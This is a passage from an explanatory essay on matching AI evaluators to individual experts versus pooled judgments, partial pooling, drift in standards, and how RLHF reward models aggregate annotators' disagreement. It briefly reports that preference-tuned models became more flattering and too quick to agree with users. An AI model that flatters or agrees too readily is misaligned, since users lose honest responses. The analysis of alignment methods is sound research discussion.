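The personalized evaluator led on five of the six criteria by Jaccard score, on four by top-half overlap, and on four with GPT-5 mini. The aggregate evaluator did better on innovativeness by both selection measures, and with GPT-5 mini the two evaluators nearly tied on it. The experts agreed most on innovativeness, so colleagues' scores should be nearly as informative there as the expert's own.

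### What the personalized evaluator learned

Some of the personalized evaluator's advantage may come simply from learning how strict the expert is. In one case that Hirota and colleagues describe in detail, the idea was to adapt medical-records software to the roles of different staff. The expert and the personalized evaluator both gave it a 2 for innovativeness, while the aggregate evaluator gave it a 4. Yet the two evaluators described the idea similarly and differed mainly in how favorably they judged it.

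Top-half overlap removes constant differences in strictness, because it compares only which ideas each side ranks highest. Averaged over the six criteria, the overlap was 0.62 for the personalized evaluator and 0.58 for the aggregate one. The personalized evaluator led by much more on technical validity (0.17) and market size (0.18), which suggests that it had learned something about what those experts looked for.

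Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts followed different but structured standards, partly because the experts agreed more on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. Jaccard scores for agreement on above-average ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.89, while many of the alphas for exact scores were near zero. But chance agreement gives an alpha of about zero and a Jaccard score of about one third. If two people each pick half of the ideas at random, about a quarter of the ideas will be picked by both and three-quarters by at least one. Two of the 14 Jaccard scores between experts were 0.33.

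Ties can raise the chance level further. With only four or five possible scores, many ideas score exactly the median, and if these count as "above" it, each set is larger than half. The figures for technical validity suggest that this happened. Two exact halves with an overlap of 0.455 would have a Jaccard score of 0.29, but the aggregate evaluator's score was 0.594.

If two random sets each contain a share p of the ideas, their expected score is p/(2 − p), or 0.67 when p is 80%. The highest score between experts was 0.89, for need validity in materials chemistry. Two random sets would have the same expected score if each contained 94% of the ideas. Alpha for the same scores was 0.05.

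The evaluators' explanations are also weak evidence about how the experts think. The more two experts agreed, the more similar their personalized evaluators' reasons were (a correlation of 0.31), and the other evaluators showed no such pattern. But the zero-shot evaluator wasn't told whose scores it was predicting, so its reasons could not vary with the expert. The evaluators were also prompted to give the score before the reason, so similar reasons may have followed from similar scores.

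The aggregate evaluator had two disadvantages that a real pool would not have. It never saw the target expert's scores, which a developer pooling everyone's data would include. It also saw no more examples than the personalized evaluator, although a pool's main advantage is that it has more. The experiment therefore compares nine scores from the expert with nine from other people, but a developer is more likely to be choosing between nine from the expert and several hundred from everyone.

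The study also measured only fidelity to the target expert, not how the business ideas turned out. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2025) examined outcomes for 2,650 startups from 67 venture competitions. Startups whose scores varied more between judges later had more funding and higher revenues and were more likely to exit successfully, especially if their propositions were distinctive. An evaluator that learned only the average score or copied one judge would lose the information about disagreement. However, the correlation does not show which of the disagreeing judges was right.

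*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* reports that testing an AI evaluator against pooled labels, a common method, often makes the evaluator appear to match or surpass human raters when the raters disagree with one another.

### Some experts were much harder to copy

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine people who had scored ideas for the same project, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, reproduce each expert's scores. They tried prompts with and without examples, fine-tuning, and model editing, which changes a small, targeted part of a model. For editing, they also described the expert's professional background. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the expert's score. The last column shows the change, in percentage points, when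 they added the expert's own account of how they scored.

| Expert | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuning | Editing | Effect of stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0.0 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 |
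| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 |

The best result for expert D was twice the best result for expert E, and no method was best for every expert. Comparisons between methods are rough because, judging by the percentages, the second and third columns seem to be based on different numbers of test scores from the others.

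The low accuracy may be due more to the model than to the experts. Random guessing on a scale with four or five levels is right 20% to 25% of the time. Without examples, the model's accuracy was below 20% for seven of the nine experts, and more than half of its scores were wrong by at least two points. It seems to have misapplied the scales. A single edit based on one example raised its average accuracy from 16% to 22%, and five more edits raised it only to 25%.

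Lin and colleagues suggest that some criteria are harder to copy because they depend on values or outside knowledge. Accuracy averaged 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. However, the experts in the larger study agreed most on innovativeness. Accuracy of 4% is also far worse than random guessing, which points to a systematic mistake, such as scoring everything too high.

### Stated criteria and captured weights

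Adding the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine and raised it for one. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and by 5.1 when Lin and colleagues also added the experts' explanations of some example scores.

These losses come from small samples. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 43 to 148 scores per expert. If those were the sizes, using the stated criteria lost 20 correct predictions and gained three, out of about 725, and four of the seven losses were only one or two scores each. The experts also described their criteria after scoring the ideas, so some may have described standards they hadn't used. Researchers mostly use model editing to change facts, and the same descriptions might have worked better in an ordinary prompt.

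A developer can instead capture an expert's weights from past judgments and state those to the model. Weller and Barkett did this for the European Court of Human Rights and for the bank whose credit ratings they studied. For the court, they used 1,000 decisions about the right to a fair trial, with 45 yes-or-no cues, such as whether there were delays. They compared the court's captured weights with each language model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

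The earlier formula for the correlation between two experts' predictions reduces to cosine similarity when no cues correlate. If cues do correlate, two rules can make similar predictions even though their cosine similarity is low.

Before the ten models received any guidance, their similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Weller and Barkett then told each model which cues were strong, moderate and weak indicators in the court's past decisions. Similarity rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had started at −0.06. Models that already resembled the court changed little.

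The same guidance had much less effect on credit ratings, where no model's similarity to the bank rose above 0.21. The models gave more weight to cues such as the applicant's checking account, whose average share rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But the bank had also relied on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, and four of the five models gave this cue less weight than before, while the fifth did not change. This is a failure if the goal is to match the bank, but a lender subject to discrimination law might prefer it. The models may also have been bad at the task, since their accuracy was close to chance.

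These experiments suggest that captured weights can guide a model where an expert's own description does not, but the two studies used different tasks, models and methods. Nobody has yet compared how the same model performs with an expert's stated criteria and with the weights captured from that expert's scores.

Concrete statements of preference are more useful than abstract ones. Chen and colleagues found that people's requests for shorter or longer answers in earlier conversations predicted how much they rewarded longer AI responses, while their relative ratings of abstract qualities, such as creativity, did not. A developer who wants to know how much an expert values detail might therefore learn more by asking which of two reports is too long than by asking how important thoroughness is.

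Language models' accounts of how they weight cues need the same caution. In the credit task, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases. But that cue's share of the model's fitted weights was 0.15 before Weller and Barkett described the bank's weights to it, and only 0.03 afterwards.

### Drift in an expert's standards

An evaluator can also stop matching an expert because the expert's standards change. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some ideas after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues don't report the number of scores, but the percentages fit eight or a multiple of eight. If there were only eight, the 95% confidence interval for the unchanged share would be about 9% to 76%.

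Instability of this size would limit how well any evaluator could match the expert. Suppose an expert gives an idea its usual score half the time, one point more a quarter of the time and one point less a quarter of the time. Two of the expert's own scores would then match 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²). An evaluator that had learned the expert's habits perfectly would always give the usual score and would match the expert 50% of the time. The 45.9% for expert D is much closer to that limit than to 100%.

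Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, studied how consistently 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas. Each rated seven ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. One idea, adapted from a published paper, was the same both times. The overall ratings of that idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their rating exactly. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the researchers may not have become more generous as a group.

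The researchers also rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much these qualities counted towards the overall ratings. This makes inconsistency or shifts in strictness a more likely explanation than a new rule. However, the test used weights for the whole group, so it could have missed individual researchers changing in opposite directions.

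Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas for each researcher. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier AI-generated ones. After the team subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Fitting the evaluator may therefore not have helped, but the interval also allows for a modest improvement. Subtracting the change in a single rating adds a lot of noise, and repeating several ideas per person would have given a better correction.

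People's general preferences can be more stable than their ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 people what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with an earlier statement is an easier test than rating the same response again, since people could endorse a broad statement without applying it the same way each time.

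Repeated choices alone do not show whether someone has changed their mind. In the study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, people made hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney, and their preferences shifted within days. The paper recommends also collecting people's reasons, because the choices could not explain the changes.

The right fix depends on why the expert's scores changed. A developer can reduce random inconsistency by collecting more scores. If only the expert's strictness has shifted, the developer can have the expert rescore a few ideas to measure the shift and correct for it. If the expert now weighs the criteria differently, the developer needs new training data and must decide whether the system should follow the old standard or the new one.

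### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between copying an expert and copying a pool. It starts with the pool's average rule and moves towards the expert's own as more of the expert's scores become available. The weight on the expert's own data is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance between experts' rules, σ² is the noise in each judgment and n is the number of judgments from the expert. The pool gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

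The formula comes from balancing two kinds of error. An estimate from the expert's own data has an error variance of σ²/n, which shrinks as the scores accumulate. The pool's average is wrong for this expert by an amount with variance τ², however many scores the expert gives. If the pool is large enough for its average to be precise, the expected squared error of the combination is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

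The formula for w makes this as small as possible. The table uses τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.4.

| Scores from the expert | Weight on own data | Error, pool only | Error, own data only | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.0036 |

Suppose experts on average give novelty a weight of 0.50, and a new expert's first five scores suggest 0.80. Partial pooling moves the estimate a third of the way from the average toward the expert's own figure, to 0.60. If 40 scores still suggested 0.80, the estimate would be 0.74. The expert's own scores and the pool average estimate the expert's weight equally well when the number of scores equals σ²/τ², where σ² is the noise variance of a single score and τ² is the variance in weights between experts. In this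 example, that is ten scores.

An analyst can estimate τ², the variance in weights due to real policy differences between experts, by fitting a separate rule to each expert. If the weights fitted to five scores per expert have a variance of 0.12, and noise accounts for 0.08, the remaining 0.04 is τ². If tests show no real policy differences, τ² is close to zero and fitting the evaluator to the pool is enough.

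Tastes in photographs and art show both ends of this range. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) predicted how individuals would rank new images. They used other raters to learn the average taste and how people differ from it, then adjusted the prediction using the individual's own ratings. The figures are rank correlations with the person's actual ratings.

| Images and own ratings used | Own ratings only | Other raters only | Combined |
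|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 ratings | 0.325 | 0.640 | 0.648 |
| Photographs, 100 ratings | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.676 |
| Artworks, 10 ratings | 0.265 | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| Artworks, 100 ratings | 0.554 | 0.421 | 0.627 |

For photographs, other people's ratings predicted a person's ranking better than 100 of that person's own ratings did. Tastes in art differ more, so for art the person's own 100 ratings did better than the pool. Combining the pool with the person's own ratings worked best in every comparison. Among 140 people with 1,000 ratings of photographs each, the combination's lead over their own ratings alone shrank to 0.008.

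*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used the formula to estimate how strictly each of 1,394 people scored AI responses from 0 to 100, and how widely they spread their scores. The typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everybody, 23.7 with a separate adjustment for each person and 23.3 with partial pooling. But accuracy in predicting which of two responses a person would prefer stayed at 68.3%, because shifting or stretching all of a person's predicted scores doesn't change their order.

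Kirk and colleagues compared a language model tuned on many people's pooled preferences with one that also learned from each user's own. When users chose among first responses from four models, they picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, and the original model, without this tuning, 22.0%. After longer conversations, users did not rank the personalized model first significantly more often than the pooled one. Most of the benefit therefore came from the pooled preferences. Tuning also made the models more likely to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and users rewarded this, so matching someone's preferences more closely is not always an improvement.

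Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how much they valued longer responses, but that a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure such differences. This is probably why individual data added so little. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets correlated only 0.02 on average. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11. These results and those of Raj and Kirk and colleagues are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same original group of 1,500 participants.

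Neither evaluator in the business-idea study pooled explicitly. With nine scores and the variances from the example, the best weight on the expert's own data would be 0.47, with the rest on the pool. The real variances are unknown, and a language model may do some pooling on its own. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* describes models that learn general patterns in training and adapt to a person through examples in the input, without anyone setting the amount of pooling. A personalized evaluator probably also relies on what it learned from other people when nine examples leave it uncertain.

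Drift makes an expert's own scores less useful than the formula implies if they all come from one day. A strict mood affects every score that day, so collecting more of them does not average it out. If these daily shifts have a variance of δ², the best weight becomes

τ² / (τ² + δ² + σ²/n)

If δ² is 0.02 and the other values stay the same, 40 scores from one day get a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.80, and adding more scores from that day can't raise it above 0.67. Ten scores from each of four days would get a weight of 0.73, because the daily shifts partly cancel out.

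All of these formulas are designed to match the expert's judgment. As the expert supplies more scores, spread over more days, the weight approaches 1 and the system copies the expert completely, including any errors in the expert's rule. A developer who wants accuracy may do better to stay close to the pool, even with thousands of the expert's scores, if the pooled experts' errors differ enough to cancel out.

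Partial pooling also works badly if experts fall into opposing camps, because the overall average may be a rule that no expert uses. Pooling within each camp avoids this if the developer has enough data to tell which camp a new expert belongs to, but it doesn't help people who resemble no one in the pool. Jadhav and colleagues note that their method pulls predictions towards majority taste and serves these people least well.

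## Whose weights should count when experts disagree about values?

When experts disagree about values, whose weights should count depends on who has the authority to decide, whom the decision affects and who will answer for it. Expertise alone can't settle the question, because no outcome can show that one set of weights is more accurate than another. Developers often make this choice without noticing, because the usual way of training AI systems on people's preferences resolves disagreements with a particular voting rule.

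Suppose two doctors agree on the survival chances of every patient who needs a kidney, but one gives more weight to age and the other to time spent waiting. The hospital can eventually learn whether the survival estimates were right, but it will never observe the correct weight for waiting time. This means there is no criterion for judging the weights, so achievement (r_a), knowledge (G) and predictability (R_e) are undefined. The validity in the earlier formula for how much averaging helps is also undefined.

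Averaging can still look like an improvement. If n judges' judgments correlate ρ with one another, their average correlates with the judgments of one more person from the same group by

ρ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the earlier formula with the newcomer's judgments in place of the criterion. If ρ is 0.3, one judge correlates 0.30 with the newcomer and the average of ten judges correlates 0.49. The increase shows only that the average is more typical of the group than one member is, because it would be the same whether the group was right, wrong or arguing about something with no right answer.

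### Moral error and fairness

Some moral disagreement may still be error. People may not know the relevant facts, may favour their own interests or may answer carelessly. Averaging cancels careless errors, as it does in clinical ratings, but not a prejudice that most of the group shares. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* therefore recommends designing studies of public values to reduce prejudice and self-interest, so that the results come closer to people's considered judgments. Training in ethics is not a reliable substitute for careful study design. *Malleable Morality*, which discusses experts who advise on health policy, notes that moral experts do not always reason well.

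Ignorance may not be the main cause of moral disagreement, because information and discussion do not always reduce it. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes a group of New Zealanders who heard evidence and arguments about changing the law and then deliberated together. Several changed their minds, but the group became more polarised instead of reaching a consensus. One group is little evidence, but it suggests that a well-informed panel can remain divided.

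Fairness may also justify pooling, even if pooling is no more accurate. If a decision affects many people, each of them has some claim to be counted, but this does not settle how to count them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If a society's preferences follow the standard axioms for choices under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine how much weight each member gets. Equal weights, which seem the obvious choice, require a common scale for strength of preference. Otherwise, someone who states every preference twice as strongly gets twice the influence.

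### The Denver bullet study

In 1976, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described how they had tried to separate facts from values in a dispute over police ammunition. Dhami and Mumpower recount that in 1974 the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed bullets, saying these too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, claiming that they flattened on impact and so were less likely to pass through someone or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries.

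Both sides called on ballistics experts, and the public hearings became arguments about particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman thought that policymakers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts, while ballistics experts were acting as poor policymakers. They divided the work differently:

1. Policymakers identified what mattered, which was stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders.
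2. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on these three dimensions, without saying which bullet the city should choose.
3. Hammond and Adelman gave the dimensions equal weights and combined them with the experts' ratings.

The resulting bullet was better at stopping people than the standard one and less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The police and the city council both accepted it.

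Since the new bullet was better on every dimension, anyone who gave the three dimensions positive weights would have preferred it to the old one. The disputants did not need to agree on the weights to agree on that. They did need weights to choose among the better bullets, where the dimensions could trade off. Invented scores out of 10, with higher scores always better, show the difference:

| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding serious injury | Protecting bystanders | Average of all three |
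|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 |

Both A and B are better than the standard bullet under any positive weights. Equal weights favour A, but someone who cared mostly about stopping effectiveness would choose B.

Giving the three dimensions equal weight was also not fully neutral, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. The concern behind both ratings therefore counted about twice as much as stopping effectiveness. Treating the last two columns of the table as one dimension would give A a score of 6.5 and B a score of 7.0, which would change the recommendation.

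The method also assumed that the three dimensions covered everything that mattered and that people would accept trade-offs between them. The dimensions did not include who was likely to be shot, although minority groups were among the objectors. A proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned such bullets. Someone who supports such a ban may be treating injury as a limit that no amount of stopping effectiveness can justify crossing, rather than giving it a large weight.

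The facts also depended on judgment. Researchers cannot directly test how well a bullet stops people, so LESL's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, from a laboratory at the US National Bureau of Standards, ranked cartridges using a model of human incapacitation. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, considers a "science court", in which expert judges would rule on factual disputes, and notes that it is hard to show that something has no harmful effect. The ruling may then depend on which side has to prove its case, and deciding which side that should be is partly a question of values.

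Even when people agree on the probabilities, they must weigh one kind of mistake against another to make a yes-or-no decision. Hammond made this a theme of his 1996 book on social policy. Suppose two judges both think a defendant has a 40% chance of fleeing if released. The first thinks releasing someone who flees is twice as bad as jailing someone who would have stayed, and so jails anyone whose chance of fleeing is above one third. The second thinks jailing someone who would have stayed is four times as bad as releasing someone who flees, and so jails only above 80%. The first would jail this defendant and the second would not, although neither has made a factual mistake.

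### What preference training does with disagreement

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard version assumes that the probability of someone preferring response a to response b depends on the difference between their scores, u:

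P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

This would make sense if the annotators shared one set of values and differed only through random inconsistency. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators' values differ, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by how often people prefer it, on average, to the other responses.

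Fitting the model means adjusting each score until the response's average predicted chance of winning a comparison equals its actual average win rate. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted chance of winning, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose users ask a chatbot about a risky home remedy, and it can answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the full answer first, the cautious answer second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

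| Response | Preferred to full answer | Preferred to cautious answer | Preferred to refusal | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Cautious answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer the full one. The fitted scores imply that 58% prefer the cautious answer to the full one, but only 40% do. The model cannot fit all three percentages at once because it assumes everyone shares a single scale.

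The next stage of training can magnify this small difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula that multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving a response by e^(βu), where u is the response's score and β is how strongly training pushes toward high scores. If the chatbot was originally equally likely to give either answer and β is 10, it ends up giving the cautious answer about 21 times as often as the full one.

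Whether this is a good result depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over those backed by a narrower majority. Supporters can call this compromise, while critics complain that it rewards blandness.

The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the comparison. The refusal is nobody's first choice, but if the developer removes it, the full answer wins by 60% to 40%. Near-duplicates can change the result too. If the developer adds three rewordings of the cautious answer, and annotators split evenly between the four versions, each version's average falls to 58% and the full answer wins again. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer.

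### Strength of feeling and hidden criteria

Comparisons also show only which response someone prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American financial aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users one point worse off and the other 20% ten points better off. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

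Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to count strength of feeling has to collect other information, such as ratings. The researchers add that giving full weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous, since the people with the strongest feelings don't always have the most at stake.

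Annotators can disagree because they received different instructions, rather than because they differ as people. In one widely used dataset, some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's training data did not show which instruction applied to each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to requests designed to trick a chatbot, where one response handled the request safely and the other gave the harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

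A reward model can be trained to predict a range of scores for each response, which shows where the underlying judgments conflict. In one version, judging responses by the low end of this range reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness. This effectively gives objections more weight than support. That works well when the objection is that a response is dangerous, but it would also let a minority block a response for bad reasons.

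### Making the voting rule a choice

Later research treats the voting rule as something a developer can choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training objectives as implicit rules for aggregating preferences. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces objectives that approximate other voting rules. These include the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, and the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that conflicts least with individual preferences.

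Some developers already use the Copeland rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' choices with a single majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model. In the home-remedy example, this step changes the winner from the cautious answer to the full one.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses Nash learning, which trains a model directly on comparisons to find a response, or a mixture of responses, that no alternative beats on average. The paper proposes instead to reflect groups in proportion to their share of the population. For the home-remedy question, the methods give quite different results:

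| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard reward model (Borda) | Cautious answer |
| Majority label for each pair (Copeland) | Full answer |
| Least conflict with individual rankings (Kemeny) | Full answer |
| Nash learning | Full answer |
| Proportional to each group's size | Full answer 60% of the time, cautious answer 40% |
| Greatest average benefit | Depends on how strongly each group feels |

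The Borda result may not describe every real system. It assumes that the reward model learns what share of people prefer each response in every pair, but real datasets are much sparser. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Another problem arises when the reward model can only use a weighted sum of the responses' features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that such a model can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers. Their example uses two nearly identical responses, so it doesn't show that this failure is common.

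Voting rules also affect whether people answer honestly. Under the Borda count, the 60% who prefer the full answer could make it win by falsely ranking the cautious answer last. The cautious answer's average score would fall from 70% to 40%, while the full answer's would stay at 60%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for methods that nobody can manipulate like this. They assume, as judgment analysis usually does, that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of an option's features. One method that nobody can manipulate is to pick a person at random and use that person's weights. Lying doesn't help, because a person's answers matter only if that person is picked, and then honest answers give the result they want. Everyone has an equal chance of being picked, but each time the method follows one person's weights rather than an aggregate.

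A separate vote on each question the system will face also passes, because it counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. But as in the doctrinal paradox, the results of separate votes on linked questions can contradict one another.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. With a limit of five points in the Pell Grant example, the chatbot could not withhold information worth ten points to low-income students, whatever most users preferred. Somebody still has to set the limit, but people can read and dispute it more easily than a value judgment implicit in a training objective.

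### Choosing whose views count

A developer can also decide explicitly which people a system should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes a system that learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item, such as a possibly abusive social media comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example that half its members should be women because women are common targets of online abuse. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would label the item and combines the predictions.

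Jury learning uses the same kind of information as the networks with separate outputs for each annotator, but also requires someone to decide whose outputs count. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, the juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications. That figure doesn't measure whether the new classifications were better.

Such a jury's verdict combines predictions of how people who labelled other comments would judge this one, without any of them considering it. These predictions may be poor for people who labelled few comments. Choosing jurors by demographic group also assumes that group membership indicates the relevant point of view. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) warn against this assumption in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. Belonging to a marginalised group does not by itself give someone the knowledge that members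 of the group may gain from experience.

In 2022, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions such as battlefield triage, where trusted experts disagree and there may be no right answer. The programme aims to measure the attributes that guide a particular decision-maker, rather than pool the judgments of many, and to build algorithms that share those attributes. It also aims to test whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm that matches a human they trust.

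Brian Hu and colleagues reported early work of this kind in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They wrote 62 medical triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", which means prioritizing patients by how much they are to blame for what happened. They then told language models to decide as someone high or low in an attribute would, and found that prompts alone could shift the models' choices toward the chosen profile. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), several of the same researchers had a language model estimate how strongly each option expresses several attributes and choose the option closest to a target profile. They tested this on general moral questions and chatbot responses instead of triage.

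These methods measure how faithfully a system follows a profile, not whether the profile is good. A system that faithfully gives blameless patients priority will satisfy medics who agree with that priority and appal those who don't. Willingness to delegate is also an imperfect test, because the person delegating is usually not the patient who has to live with the decision.

### Legitimacy and accountability

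A patient who loses out under someone else's values may still have reason to accept the decision, either because the decision-makers were likely to be right or because they had the authority to decide. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) that current alignment methods provide neither reason when people reasonably disagree. They consider crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow written principles. Having many annotators does not make a moral judgment correct, and nobody elected the annotators or the company that wrote the principles.

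This is a strong objection to treating the average annotator as an authority. It is weaker when users can choose a different system, since they do not all have to accept the same values. It is strongest where people cannot opt out, as in policing, courts and organ allocation.

Fazelpour and Fleisher object to an earlier problem, "perspectival homogenization", in which developers discard relevant disagreement without good reason. A majority vote can remove a minority's judgments completely, while an average only dilutes them. Selecting a narrow group of annotators can also exclude those judgments before anyone votes. They cite systems that wrongly labelled posts in African American English as toxic. The discarded judgments in that case might have come from the people who understood the language best.

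That example is partly about accuracy, and Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters beyond political or subjective tasks, because a dissenter may have noticed something everyone else missed. They recommend recording disagreements, asking people for their reasons as well as their verdicts, and thinking about who hears whose opinions before deciding. But not every disagreement is useful, and these steps take time. Even with a complete record of disagreement, a hospital would still have to decide which patient should get the kidney.

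One argument for following a single expert is that someone has to make the decision and answer for it. A named person can explain the decision, hear an appeal and lose their job over it. A pooled rule may have no one who can defend it. For example, if it averages two clinicians' weights into a policy neither believes in, neither can honestly justify it to a patient.

Such a person's authority does not come from being the best expert, though. Adelman concluded from the Denver study that policymakers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones. Knowing about wounds does not give a ballistics expert any special right to decide how much risk bystanders should bear. The citizens' jury paper similarly suggests that a vote may be the only reasonable way to settle assisted dying, but that elected representatives should perhaps cast it, because it is hard to inform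 every voter properly.

Accountability does not end the disagreement. In 1988, the Los Angeles Police Commission refused to reconsider a trial of hollow-point bullets, despite appeals from civil rights organisations, and would not reopen public hearings (*Panel Affirms Its Approval of Hollow-Point Bullet Use*, Los Angeles Times). Its president said the commission would change the ammunition if the bullets did not work. The objectors at least knew who had made the decision and whom to press for a different one.

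An AI system that copies an official is not accountable in this way, and its output only predicts what the official would decide. The official can take responsibility for that output only if they can see and change the weights. The Denver method allows this, because a city council can change the weights without asking the ballistics experts to rate the bullets again. A system trained directly on a doctor's past triage decisions mixes the doctor's forecasts with the doctor's priorities, so a hospital that rejects the priorities cannot easily keep the forecasts.
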